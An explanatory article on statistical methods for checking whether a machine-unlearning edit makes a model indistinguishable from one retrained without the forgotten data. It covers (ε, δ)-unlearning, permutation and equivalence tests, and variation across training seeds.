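# Statistical tests for whether an edited model matches one trained without the data

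## The claim and the models it compares

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning concerned with removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Its methods edit the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer who has used one usually claims that the model is now as it would have been had the data never been in the training set. Inspecting the weights can't confirm this. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model, unlike a database, has no entry for each training example that a developer could find and delete. The direct check is to train another model without the data and test whether anyone can tell the edited model apart from it. Two training runs on identical data end in slightly different weights, so the comparison has to be statistical.

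### Three models and ten pictures

Suppose a developer has trained an image classifier, a program that labels photographs, on 50,000 labelled pictures, and someone now wants ten of them removed. Nine are ordinary photographs of cats, and the tenth shows a cat but is mislabelled "chair". These ten pictures form the forget set, and the other 49,990 form the retain set. The *original model* learned from all 50,000. The *edited model* is the original after a procedure meant to remove the influence of the ten. The *retrained model* starts from fresh random weights and learns only from the retain set.

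The edit can simply be further training on the retain set, in the hope that this weakens the influence of the ten pictures on the model. Gradient ascent, a more forceful method, reverses the training step on the forget set, changing the weights to make the recorded labels less likely.

The original model will very likely give all ten pictures their recorded labels. The retrained model will probably label all ten "cat", because the retain set holds plenty of other cats and nothing that links the mislabeled one to chairs. Its labels would then match the recorded ones on nine pictures and differ on one, and a perfect edit would produce the same result. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the edit should remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. If all ten pictures had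 been ordinary cats, the original model would already have come close to matching the retrained one without any edit.

### Who makes the claim

Privacy law was the early motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, with exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read it as also covering models trained on those data, although Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still debated. They also point out that deleting a whole model, which thousands of other people's data helped to train, would be an extreme response to one person's request. Unlearning is an option between deleting the model and leaving it unchanged.

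Copyright holders have a similar interest, and lawsuits over books and code have sharpened it. Developers worried about safety want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers have a quieter use for the same comparison, which is to find out what some data taught a model. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed a memorization score for this in 2020, and Triantafillou and colleagues build on it:

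mem(x) = Pr[the model gives x its recorded label, when trained with x] − Pr[the same, when trained without x]

The probabilities are taken over the random choices made in training. Suppose 98 of 100 models trained with the mislabelled cat call it a chair, and 1 of 100 trained without it does. The score is then 0.97. For an ordinary cat, the two counts might be 99 and 96, giving a score of 0.03. An edit that matched retraining would let researchers get the second term without training the extra models.

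### Why retraining is the reference, and why developers seldom run it

A model retrained without the data is a good reference because the data cannot have affected its weights, but retraining is expensive.

Retraining a small network is fairly quick. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, timed a ResNet-18, a standard small image classifier. Training took roughly 16 to 22 minutes on average, while most of the edits they tried took under half a minute. For a large language model, retraining means discarding all the original training, and deletion requests keep arriving. A developer can batch them, but each batch still requires a full training run.

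*Exact unlearning* takes less computation than retraining from scratch and keeps the guarantee. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. Removing a picture then means retraining only the model whose shard contained it. *SoK* (2026), a survey, notes that using more shards reduces the retraining for each deletion but leaves more models to train and maintain. The saving also shrinks when the forget set is scattered across shards. Ten pictures spread at random over twenty shards will land in about eight of them, so the developer still redoes about 40% of the training. The scheme has to be in place from the start, so it doesn't help with a model trained in the ordinary way.

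Everything else is *approximate unlearning*, which edits the finished weights to come close to the result of retraining. How close it comes has to be measured, and that requires retrained models for comparison. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report on a 2023 competition in which nearly 1,200 teams wrote edits for a classifier that guesses people's ages from photographs of their faces. The rules limited each edit to roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take, yet the organisers needed 512 retrained models to score the entries. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that an approximate method defeats its own purpose if every use of it requires an evaluation that takes more computation than retraining. They suggest testing a method thoroughly once and then relying on it for new forget sets, which is only safe if there is strong evidence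 that its performance carries over.

For the largest models, even one retraining run may be infeasible. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept this but oppose changing the definition for that reason. They want developers to name the best available substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before the disputed data was added, and to state what it fails to approximate.

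### Missing in either direction

An edit can leave traces of the forget set in the model. The age classifier in the competition scored 98.98% on its full training set. Models retrained without the forget set, which was about 2% of the data, still classified 85.6% of the forget-set faces correctly. After a simple edit, one further pass over the retain set, the original model classified 93.6% of them correctly, eight points above the retrained models.

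An edit can also do too much, which is easy to miss because a lower score on the forget set looks like more thorough forgetting. In *MUSE*, a benchmark for language models, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on BBC news articles and then tried to remove a third of them. Their reference was the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining articles, which was feasible because the base model predated all the news. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much the model's output overlaps with the true text or answer.

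| Model | Continuing forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, plus a penalty for changed outputs on the retain set | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |

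The retrained model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it was not trained on, presumably because a sensible guess shares words with the right answer. Plain gradient ascent reduces that score to zero and ruins the model. The version with extra training on the retain set scores 31.0, which would look like a match on that measure alone. But it reproduces far less of the forgotten text than the retrained model does, and it has lost half its score on the articles it was supposed to keep.

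These results are from 2024, and newer work has not overturned the pattern. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that edits often move a model in roughly the right direction on the forget set but fail to reproduce the effect of retraining on the retain set.

Overshooting matters for privacy as well as quality. If the edited classifier mislabels nine ordinary cats and gets almost every other cat right, the nine stand out. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls this a "Streisand effect" in image classifiers edited by training wrong labels onto the forgotten pictures. Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs what was in its training set. When the target is an edited model, *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) frames this as separating forgotten data from unseen data, so an outsider no longer has to separate training data from unseen data.

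### Matching is different from not knowing

How much a retrained model can still do depends on what else is in the retain set. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), removing an entire class of handwritten digits and retraining lowered accuracy on that class from 0.988 to 0.000, as expected for a classifier trained without that label. A model retrained after removing ten cat images out of thousands can still recognize cats, because the other cat images remain in the retain set.

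The same is true of text, since facts rarely appear in only one document. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give the example of an earthquake described in both a newspaper article and Wikipedia. If the article is removed, the model should lose its wording but keep the earthquake's magnitude and date. To measure this, they invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes twelve who appear nowhere else. A model retrained without one document should fail on questions about that document's twelve but still answer questions about the shared sixty. An edited model does not match it if the edit wipes out all seventy-two or makes the model refuse every question on the subject. Bogen and colleagues add that a model can produce removed content even when no copy of it remains, for instance by generating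 a particular phone number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general.

Matching a model retrained without the listed examples is enough for a deletion request, because the person asked only for their data to stop counting. It is nearly useless for removing hazardous knowledge, because a developer who removes a sample of dangerous documents and matches retraining perfectly may still have a model that learned the same things from the remaining documents. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore distinguish a reference model trained without the listed examples from one trained without *any* example of the concept they illustrate. They call aiming for the first "untraining" and aiming for the second "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for the first. The two groups disagree about terminology, but both want each claim to name its reference model.

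The broader reference is also much harder to build. To retrain an image generator without Spiderman, someone has to decide whether to remove photographs of children in Spiderman costumes.

### Deciding whether a gap means anything

Suppose the developer can afford six training runs for the cat classifier. Three produce original models from three different training seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), and the developer edits each of them. The other three produce retrained models. For every resulting model the developer records the average probability, in percent, that it assigns to the recorded labels of the ten pictures:

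- retrained: 60, 64, 71 (mean 65)
- edited: 68, 75, 79 (mean 74)

The edited models are 9 points more confident than the models trained without the data. This difference may come from information they retain about the forgotten pictures, or from random variation across the six seeds.

A test assumes a *null hypothesis* until the data give evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that edited and retrained scores come from the same distribution. If so, the labels "edited" and "retrained" are arbitrary, and every way of assigning them to the six scores was equally likely. A *permutation test* computes the gap for each assignment. There are 20 ways to choose which three scores are labeled "edited". Choosing 71, 75 and 79 gives a gap of 11 points, and the actual assignment gives 9. Swapping the labels in those two cases gives gaps of −11 and −9, which also count because an edited model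 can score either higher or lower than a retrained one. The other 16 assignments all give gaps smaller than 6.4 points.

Of the 20 assignments, 4 produce a gap at least as large as the real one. This fraction, 4/20 = 0.20, is the *p-value*, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By a common convention, the tester rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so a 9-point gap in this experiment is not enough to reject it.

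The test can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and the 0.05 threshold keeps the chance of that to at most 5%. A *false negative* is failing to reject one that is false. *Power* is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the real difference has a given size. With three models on each side, the power is zero at the 0.05 threshold, however badly the edit failed. Even if every edited score were above every retrained score, 2 of the 20 assignments would be as extreme, giving a p-value of 0.10. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore not be evidence that the edit worked. Four models on each side give 70 assignments and a smallest p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03, but the test then rejects only if the two groups' scores do not overlap.

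Comparing more models gives a test more power, including power to detect differences that have nothing to do with the forget set. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, describes a model retrained without the forget set but with a different batch size, the number of examples that training processes at each step. A *two-sample test*, which like the permutation test above checks whether two sets of observations share a distribution, flags that model as an unlearning failure even though it never saw the data. Ribero calls this a false positive. Strictly, the test is right to reject the null hypothesis, because the two distributions do differ, and the mistake is to conclude that leftover data caused the difference.

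## How a match is defined and what a test can show

As Ribero's batch-size example shows, two models can both be free of the forget set and still differ. Before running any test, a tester therefore has to decide which training procedure without the data counts as the reference, and how far an edited model may be from it. The usual definition in machine unlearning sets the permitted distance with two numbers, ε and δ, but is much less explicit about the reference.

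### Why one pair of models is not enough

Because training is random, a large distance between the weights of the edited model and those of one retrained model proves little. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, give this as one reason such comparisons are often unreliable.

A small distance between the weights of an edited model and a retrained one doesn't prove that the edit removed every trace of the data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model in which every training example has its own weight. All weights start at zero, and a weight moves only if its example is in the training data. Suppose an edit shrinks one of these weights from 3 to 0.001. The result is very close to the retrained model, where the weight is exactly zero, but anyone who inspects the edited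 model can see that the example was in the training data.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that even identical weights would not settle whether a model was trained without the disputed data. Each training step follows the average gradient (the direction of change that reduces the error) over a small batch of examples. Thudi and colleagues replaced batches that contained the disputed example with others that gave almost the same average, and so reached practically the same weights without it. A developer could therefore leave the original model unchanged and produce a plausible training record in which the data never appeared. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, not of the resulting weights.

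Comparing distributions of models avoids part of this problem. Training with or without the forget set may produce the same weights, so the comparison is based on how often each procedure produces them. An outsider still can't tell whether the developer ran the procedure, so Thudi and colleagues want audits of the process itself.

### (ε, δ)-unlearning

Write D for the full training set and F for the forget set. Training on D gives the original model A(D), and the edit U turns it into the edited model U(A(D), F, D). Training on the retain set gives the retrained model A(D∖F). All three are random, because they depend on seeds. To score the 2023 competition, Triantafillou and colleagues used the following definition. The edit is *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every set R of possible models,

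Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

R is any property that a tester might look for in a model. Suppose the property is calling the mislabelled cat a chair, and 2% of retrained models and 12% of edited models have it. If δ is 0, e^ε must be at least 6, so ε must be at least 1.79. When ε is small, it is roughly the permitted relative difference, so at ε = 0.05 the two probabilities can differ by about 5%. The other number, δ, is an absolute allowance added to this. It covers rare traces that retraining could never produce, since their probability under retraining is 0 and multiplying 0 by e^ε still gives 0. If ε and δ are both 0, the two distributions are identical.

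The inequalities come from *differential privacy*, a condition on the training algorithm. It requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε plus an additive δ. Guo and colleagues adapted it to deletion as *certified removal*, which compares the edited model with one retrained without the deleted data. They edit linear models with a single correction step computed from the curvature of the error. Random noise added during training hides whatever the step fails to remove. For least-squares regression the step is exact, so they reach ε = 0 without noise.

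A differentially private model satisfies certified removal for one record without any change to the model. The bound loosens for larger forget sets. With δ = 0, a model that guarantees ε = 0.1 for one record guarantees only ε = 1.0 for ten. Certified removal doesn't require differential privacy, however. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one, isn't differentially private, but deleting a stored example leaves exactly the classifier that retraining would produce.

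*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) changed the reference with which the edited model is compared to a model trained without the data and then put through the edit with an empty deletion request. If the edit adds noise to the weights, the reference gets the same noise, so ordinary training doesn't need to add any. The drawback is that the edited model matches a noisy version of the retrained model, which may be less accurate than the version without noise.

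More recent definitions are looser still. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) require only that some reference algorithm exists that uses only the retain set. This makes proofs possible for more methods, but it also allows useless edits. For example, overwriting all the weights with random numbers achieves ε = δ = 0, because the reference algorithm is allowed to ignore the retain set and draw random numbers too. The guarantee rules out leftover information about the forget set, but it doesn't show that the model is as it would have been after ordinary training without the data.

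The definitions also differ in scope. Guo and colleagues require the inequalities for every dataset and every removed example, which only a proof can establish. Triantafillou and colleagues fix one dataset and one forget set. Their definition is weaker, but testers can measure it by training models.

### The hockey-stick divergence

For given distributions P of edited models and Q of retrained models, many pairs of ε and δ satisfy the definition. The *hockey-stick divergence* gives the smallest δ for each ε. With γ = e^ε, it is

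H_γ(P‖Q) = the largest value of P(R) − γ·Q(R) over all sets R

The hockey-stick divergence H_γ is named after the graph of max(t − γ, 0), which is flat up to γ and then rises like the blade of a hockey stick. Here t is the ratio of an outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. Rearranging the definition's inequalities gives P(R) − e^ε·Q(R) ≤ δ, and the same with P and Q exchanged. So, with γ = e^ε, (ε, δ)-unlearning holds exactly when H_γ(P‖Q) and H_γ(Q‖P) are both at most δ. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) uses the same equivalence for differential privacy.

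For the mislabelled cat, where the probabilities of "chair" are 0.12 and 0.02, the calculation is short. Assume that every other model answers "cat".

| ε | e^ε | 0.12 − e^ε × 0.02 = smallest δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.69 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 1.39 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1.79 | 6 | 0 |

All four rows describe the same edit, so an ε reported without its δ is incomplete. A developer could advertise this edit as having ε = 0 and mention the δ of 0.10 in a footnote.

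The set R that attains the maximum consists of the outcomes at least e^ε times as likely under P as under Q. In the example, R contains only "chair" until the last row. Nobody can list these ratios for all possible weights of a neural network, so tests have to estimate them from samples. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) builds a two-sample test on such an estimate.

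### What ε and δ imply for a tester

Suppose a tester receives one model, which is either edited or retrained, and has to guess which. Any fixed rule for doing so amounts to a set R of models that the tester calls "edited". Two error rates describe the rule:

- The false positive rate, FPR, is the probability of calling a retrained model edited, so FPR = Pr[retrained ∈ R].
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the probability of calling an edited model retrained, so FNR = 1 − Pr[edited ∈ R].

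By the definition, Pr[edited ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained ∈ R] + δ. Substituting the error rates gives 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ, and therefore

FNR + e^ε·FPR ≥ 1 − δ

The definition also applies to the models outside R, which the tester calls "retrained". For these, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε·FNR + δ, and therefore

FPR + e^ε·FNR ≥ 1 − δ

Both error rates can't be small at once unless ε or δ is large. This holds for any tester, whatever their computing power. With δ = 0 the limits are:

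| ε | Lowest possible error if both rates are equal | Most edited models caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.4% |

At ε = 0.1, a tester can do little better than guessing at random. The guarantee is nearly worthless at ε = 5, because a tester could be right more than 99% of the time without violating it.

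*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proved the converse, that the (ε, δ) guarantee holds if every possible decision rule obeys both inequalities. One rule that violates either inequality is therefore enough to refute a claimed ε, but a rule that obeys both does not establish it, because another rule might violate them.

Audits and estimates of ε from trained models can also reveal a mismatch but cannot certify a match. Sarmasarkar and colleagues guess from edited models which batches of data were in the forget set, and convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε. The bound frequently exceeded 50 for common edits without a proof, such as gradient ascent or further training on the retain set, and was very small for methods with a proof. The small bounds are consistent with the proofs, but would not have been enough to certify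 the methods without them.

### From weights to outputs

So far R has been a set of weight settings, and even a small network has millions of weights. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore compared one number for each model and forgotten picture, derived from the probability the model assigns to the picture's correct label. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) calls any such measurement a *readout function*. Other examples are accuracy on the retain set and the number of passes over the forget set a model needs to relearn it.

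If the weights satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning, so does everything a tester can compute from them, because processing a model can't add information about how it was produced. The reverse doesn't hold, because two models whose outputs match on ten cat pictures may still differ on other inputs.

Hsu and colleagues found that an edited model can match a retrained one on the forgotten pictures but differ from it on near-copies of them. They made changes to the pictures that were too small for a person to notice, and checked whether edited models still recognized them when retrained models no longer did. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this happened for more than 7% of the forget set.

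The choice of inputs can also hide a failure. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) moves the comparison to the distribution of predictions on ordinary test inputs, partly because definitions that rely on a retrained model are hard to audit. But ten pictures the model was meant to forget may have no visible effect on predictions averaged over thousands of unrelated pictures. Anyone claiming that outputs match therefore has to specify both the readout and the inputs.

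### What the counterfactual must specify

"The model that would have resulted without the data" describes many possible models, so a developer has to decide at least the following before training a reference model.

If the training set holds two identical copies of a photograph and one owner asks for deletion, removing one copy may leave the model almost unchanged. Thudi and colleagues ask whether the developer would then be justified in doing nothing. For a deletion request, the answer may be yes. But a publisher who wants an article's influence removed would expect the reference model to be trained without reprints and long quotations as well.

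Balle and colleagues distinguish datasets that differ by a removed record from datasets in which another record has replaced it. Removing a record shrinks the training set. Replacing it keeps the size the same, but the reference model is then trained on documents the original model never saw, and a test could detect their effect.

The reference model can be trained for as many passes over the data as the original model, or for as many steps. Suppose a developer trained a language model on 9,000 articles, in batches of ten, with three passes over the data. That is 2,700 steps. After 3,000 articles are removed, three passes take only 1,800 steps. Keeping 2,700 steps means 4.5 passes over the remaining articles, and the reference may memorize them better than the original model did. Both choices are valid, but they can give different references, and an edited model might match only one of them.

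The developer must state what the comparison holds fixed, including batch size, learning rate and starting checkpoint, and how it treats randomness. Sarmasarkar and colleagues assume an observer who knows the initial weights and the order of the training data, and they require the inequalities to hold for each combination of the two. This is stricter than a comparison across all seeds, because variation between seeds can no longer hide a small trace of the forget set. The developer must also say whether the reference goes through an empty edit, as in the definition by Sekhari and colleagues.

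### Equivalence tests

A test whose null hypothesis is "no difference" tends not to reject it when there is little data, as in the six-model example. A developer who counts that result as a match therefore has an incentive to train as few models as possible.

An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the developer claiming a match. The developer first fixes a *margin*, the largest gap that would be harmless in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, in either direction, and the developer may report equivalence only after rejecting it. The standard method runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap at or above the margin and one against a gap at or below its negative. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that passing both at the 5% level is the same as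 having a 90% confidence interval entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

Suppose edited models average 0.5 percentage points more accurate on the forget set than retrained models, and the developer sets the margin at 1 point. The result depends on the *standard error*, the typical amount the measured gap would vary if the developer repeated the experiment with new seeds. For reasonably large samples, the 90% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.

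| Standard error | Test for a difference | 90% interval | Equivalence within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | p = 0.40, not significant | −0.49 to 1.49 | Not shown |
| 0.2 | p = 0.01, significant | 0.17 to 0.83 | Shown |

If the standard error is 0.6, the data are compatible with both no gap and a gap beyond the developer's margin, so the developer can claim neither a difference nor a match. If the standard error is 0.2, the gap is almost certainly real and almost certainly within the margin, so the models can be both significantly different and equivalent.

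Cutting the standard error to a third takes nine times as many models. A larger test set can't replace the extra models because it doesn't reduce variation between training runs. In one set of simulations by Knopov and Shvai, nominal 95% intervals that ignored this variation contained the true difference only about 53% of the time.

Another re-analysis covers a comparison of two training methods for image models, with two runs of each. The methods' scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the equivalence margin was 0.01. Even so, two runs per method gave only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. An 80% chance would take about twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on the variation among only four runs, and its approximate 95% range is 4 to 3,542 runs per method.

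Some recent studies of unlearning include equivalence tests. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) examined whether it matters which weights an edit can change, and measured how well the forgotten class could still be recovered from the model's internal activity. On CIFAR-10, edits to carefully selected weights, to randomly selected weights and to all weights passed the test for equivalence with one another. But the forgotten class was about 52 points more recoverable from all of these edited models than from the retrained model. A report of equivalence therefore means little unless it states what the edited model was compared with.

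*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compares edited language models with the originals on text that the edit was not meant to affect. It used an equivalence margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. One score for Dutch text fell only from 1.0 to 0.979, well inside the margin, but the test still did not establish equivalence. The paper says equivalence was "rejected" for all its main measures, which is too strong, because failing to show equivalence does not prove a difference. A test that finds no difference likewise does not prove a match.

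Choosing the margin is still a judgement, and a developer who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any model pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, instead reports the smallest margin that its data support. In the accuracy example, this would be 1.49 points with the larger standard error and 0.83 with the smaller one, and readers could decide for themselves whether that is small enough. Ribero and colleagues replace the margin with a test of whether the edited model is closer to the retrained model than to the original.

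### Equal averages

An equivalence test covers only the quantity it compares, which is usually an average. Suppose retrained models all give the label "chair" a probability between 45% and 55% for the mislabelled cat, while half the edited models give it about 10% and the other half about 90%. The retrained and edited models both average 50%, and with enough models the developer could show that the averages are equivalent within a very narrow margin.

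A tester who uses one threshold, calling a model "edited" if the probability is above 70%, would miss half the edited models. Adding a second threshold, and also calling a model "edited" if the probability is below 30%, would reduce both error rates to zero, which is incompatible with any finite ε when δ is below 1. Triantafillou and colleagues included two-threshold rules in their scoring because they found that some edits produced more sharply peaked distributions than others, and that a single threshold could not always separate these from the retrained models.

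## How much the training seed changes the result

In the six-model example, the retrained models differed from each other by up to 11 points, so a 9-point gap between edited and retrained models was unremarkable. If the scores in each group had stayed within half a point of each other, the same gap would have been much harder to attribute to chance.

### Why the same data give different models

Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in a random order, and the training seed usually fixes both. Each update builds on the previous one, so a small early difference affects every later step. Even two runs with the same seed can end with different weights, because some operations on graphics processors add numbers in an unpredictable order, which changes the rounding.

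A tester who varies only one source of randomness probably still sees most of the variation between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports on language models with 300 million parameters, with five runs for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss (the model's error in predicting text) was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Two independent contributions would have combined to about 0.0105, but five runs are too few to draw much from the difference. A tester can also leave out a source by accident. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports that its seed had set the initial weights but not the data order, and describes its reported spread as a lower bound.

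Removing a training example can change how much models vary from run to run, as well as how they score on average. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found one example in a small regression task whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more between runs. A tester therefore has to measure the spread of the original and retrained models separately, rather than assume it is the same.

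### Training seeds and editing seeds

An edited model depends on the training seed of the original model and on the editing seed. Researchers commonly vary only the editing seed. Lanyon and colleagues list earlier studies that edited a single original model three, five or ten times and averaged the results. To work out what this misses, suppose a tester trains I original models, edits each of them J times, and averages a score over all the edited models. Then

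variance of the average = (σ²_train + σ²_edit / J) / I

Here σ²_train is the variance between original models after averaging over the edits of each, and σ²_edit is the variance between edits of the same original, averaged over originals. All J edits of one original share its peculiarities, so averaging them reduces only the variation from the editing seeds. Training more originals reduces both parts.

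The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from the training seed:

ICC = σ²_train / (σ²_train + σ²_edit)

It is also the correlation between the scores of two edits of the same original. It ranges from 0, when the choice of original doesn't affect the score, to 1, when the editing seed doesn't affect it and repeating the edit adds no information.

UNSIR is an edit that trains a classifier on noise designed to damage its performance on one class, then repairs the other classes with retained pictures. For its accuracy on the forgotten class, Lanyon and colleagues estimated σ²_train at 38.6 and σ²_edit at 22.9, in squared percentage points, which gives an ICC of 0.63. (Averaging the ICCs of the individual classes gives 0.52.) The formula then yields:

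| Design | True standard deviation of the average | Standard deviation suggested by the edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 training seed, 10 edits | 6.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 1 training seed, 1,000 edits | 6.2 points | 0.15 points |
| 10 training seeds, 1 edit each | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

With one training seed and ten edits, the tester would report a 95% interval of about ±3 points. If the scores are normally distributed, that interval contains the true average only about 36% of the time. Using a thousand edits would make the reported interval ten times narrower but would hardly improve the estimate.

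Put another way, ten edits of one original carry as much information as 1.5 independently trained and edited models. In the six-model example of the permutation test, the developer edited three different originals. If all the edits had started from one original, their scores would have clustered around that model's value, and with enough edits the test would reject a true null hypothesis far too often. A tester who has several edits of each original can avoid this by averaging the scores for each original and permuting the averages.

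Repeated edits of one original model show how that model responds, so a developer with only one model to release might consider other starting models irrelevant. But those edits can't show that the method works in general, or that it will work on the developer's next model. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, makes a similar distinction between how a change in the data would affect one particular model and how it would affect the average over training runs.

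### Dividing a compute budget

If editing were as expensive as training, one edit per original would be the best use of a budget. Edits are usually much cheaper, so it can pay to run a few more. Lanyon and colleagues derive the best number of edits per original, rounded up to a whole number:

J = √[ (σ²_edit / σ²_train) × (cost of training / cost of one edit and its evaluation) ]

The rest of the budget goes into as many training seeds as it can buy. For UNSIR, training took about 995 seconds on average and an edit about 25, to which they add 180 seconds for the evaluation. The formula gives 1.7, so the tester should edit each original twice. With ten hours of computing, the alternatives compare as follows:

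| Edits per original | Training seeds affordable | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.43 points |
| 2 | 25 | 1.41 points |
| 10 | 11 | 1.93 points |
| 170 | 1 | 6.22 points |

One edit per original is almost as good as two, so a tester who doesn't know the variances loses little by making only one. The tester would lose much more by making all the edits from a single original.

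The same formula gives the number of models needed for a chosen precision. To estimate UNSIR's accuracy on the forgotten class with a 95% interval 2 points wide, a tester needs about 184 training seeds on average, with three edits each. An interval 1 point wide needs about 736 seeds, or roughly two weeks of computing for a small classifier. The number of seeds needed differs greatly between forgotten classes. The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which Lanyon and colleagues warn may fail when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, as it often is on a forgotten class.

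### What 75 training seeds revealed

Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on CIFAR-20, which sorts the same photographs into 20 broader classes. They removed either a whole class or, on CIFAR-20, one of the narrower classes inside a broad one, and repeated each setting with five different classes. Each time they used 75 training seeds with ten editing seeds each, for 750 edited models per method. They measured accuracy on test pictures from the forgotten class and from the retained classes.

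The table gives standard deviations, in percentage points, for removing a whole class. Each is the square root of the variance averaged over ten forgotten classes. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set and the original model on the other data. Random Labels trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten pictures.

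| Edit | Forgotten class, across training seeds | Forgotten class, across editing seeds | Retained classes, across training seeds | Retained classes, across editing seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, published code | 0.3 | 0.2 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| SSD, corrected code | 21.3 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 |
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

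SSD should involve no randomness, but Lanyon and colleagues found that the published code's results depended on how the editing seed shuffled the data. The method measures a weight's importance by squaring its gradient for each example and averaging the squares, but the code averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring. Two examples with gradients of 3 and −3 should give an importance of 9, but the code gave 0 if they fell in the same batch.

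With the error corrected, SSD always produces the same edited model from the same original, so repeated runs on one original can't show how much its results vary across originals. Across originals, its accuracy on the forgotten class has a standard deviation of 21 points. Poor settings may explain part of this variation, because Lanyon and colleagues did not retune the method after correcting it. They describe the corrected version as more stable across training seeds. This is true for the retained classes, but on the forgotten class the corrected version varied far more than the published code.

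The training seed doesn't always cause most of the variation. Random Labels showed no measurable spread when it removed a whole class, presumably because every edited model scored at or near zero. When it removed a narrower class, the standard deviation was 2.7 points across training seeds and 6.6 across editing seeds. A tester therefore can't assume that an ICC measured on one kind of forget set applies to another.

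Edited models typically varied more across training seeds than retrained ones, so editing can magnify differences between the original models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports similar evidence for language models, where the spread over four seeds was narrow in the first steps of an edit and then kept growing. Treating the spread of retrained models as the only source of error will understate the uncertainty in the gap between edited and retrained models.

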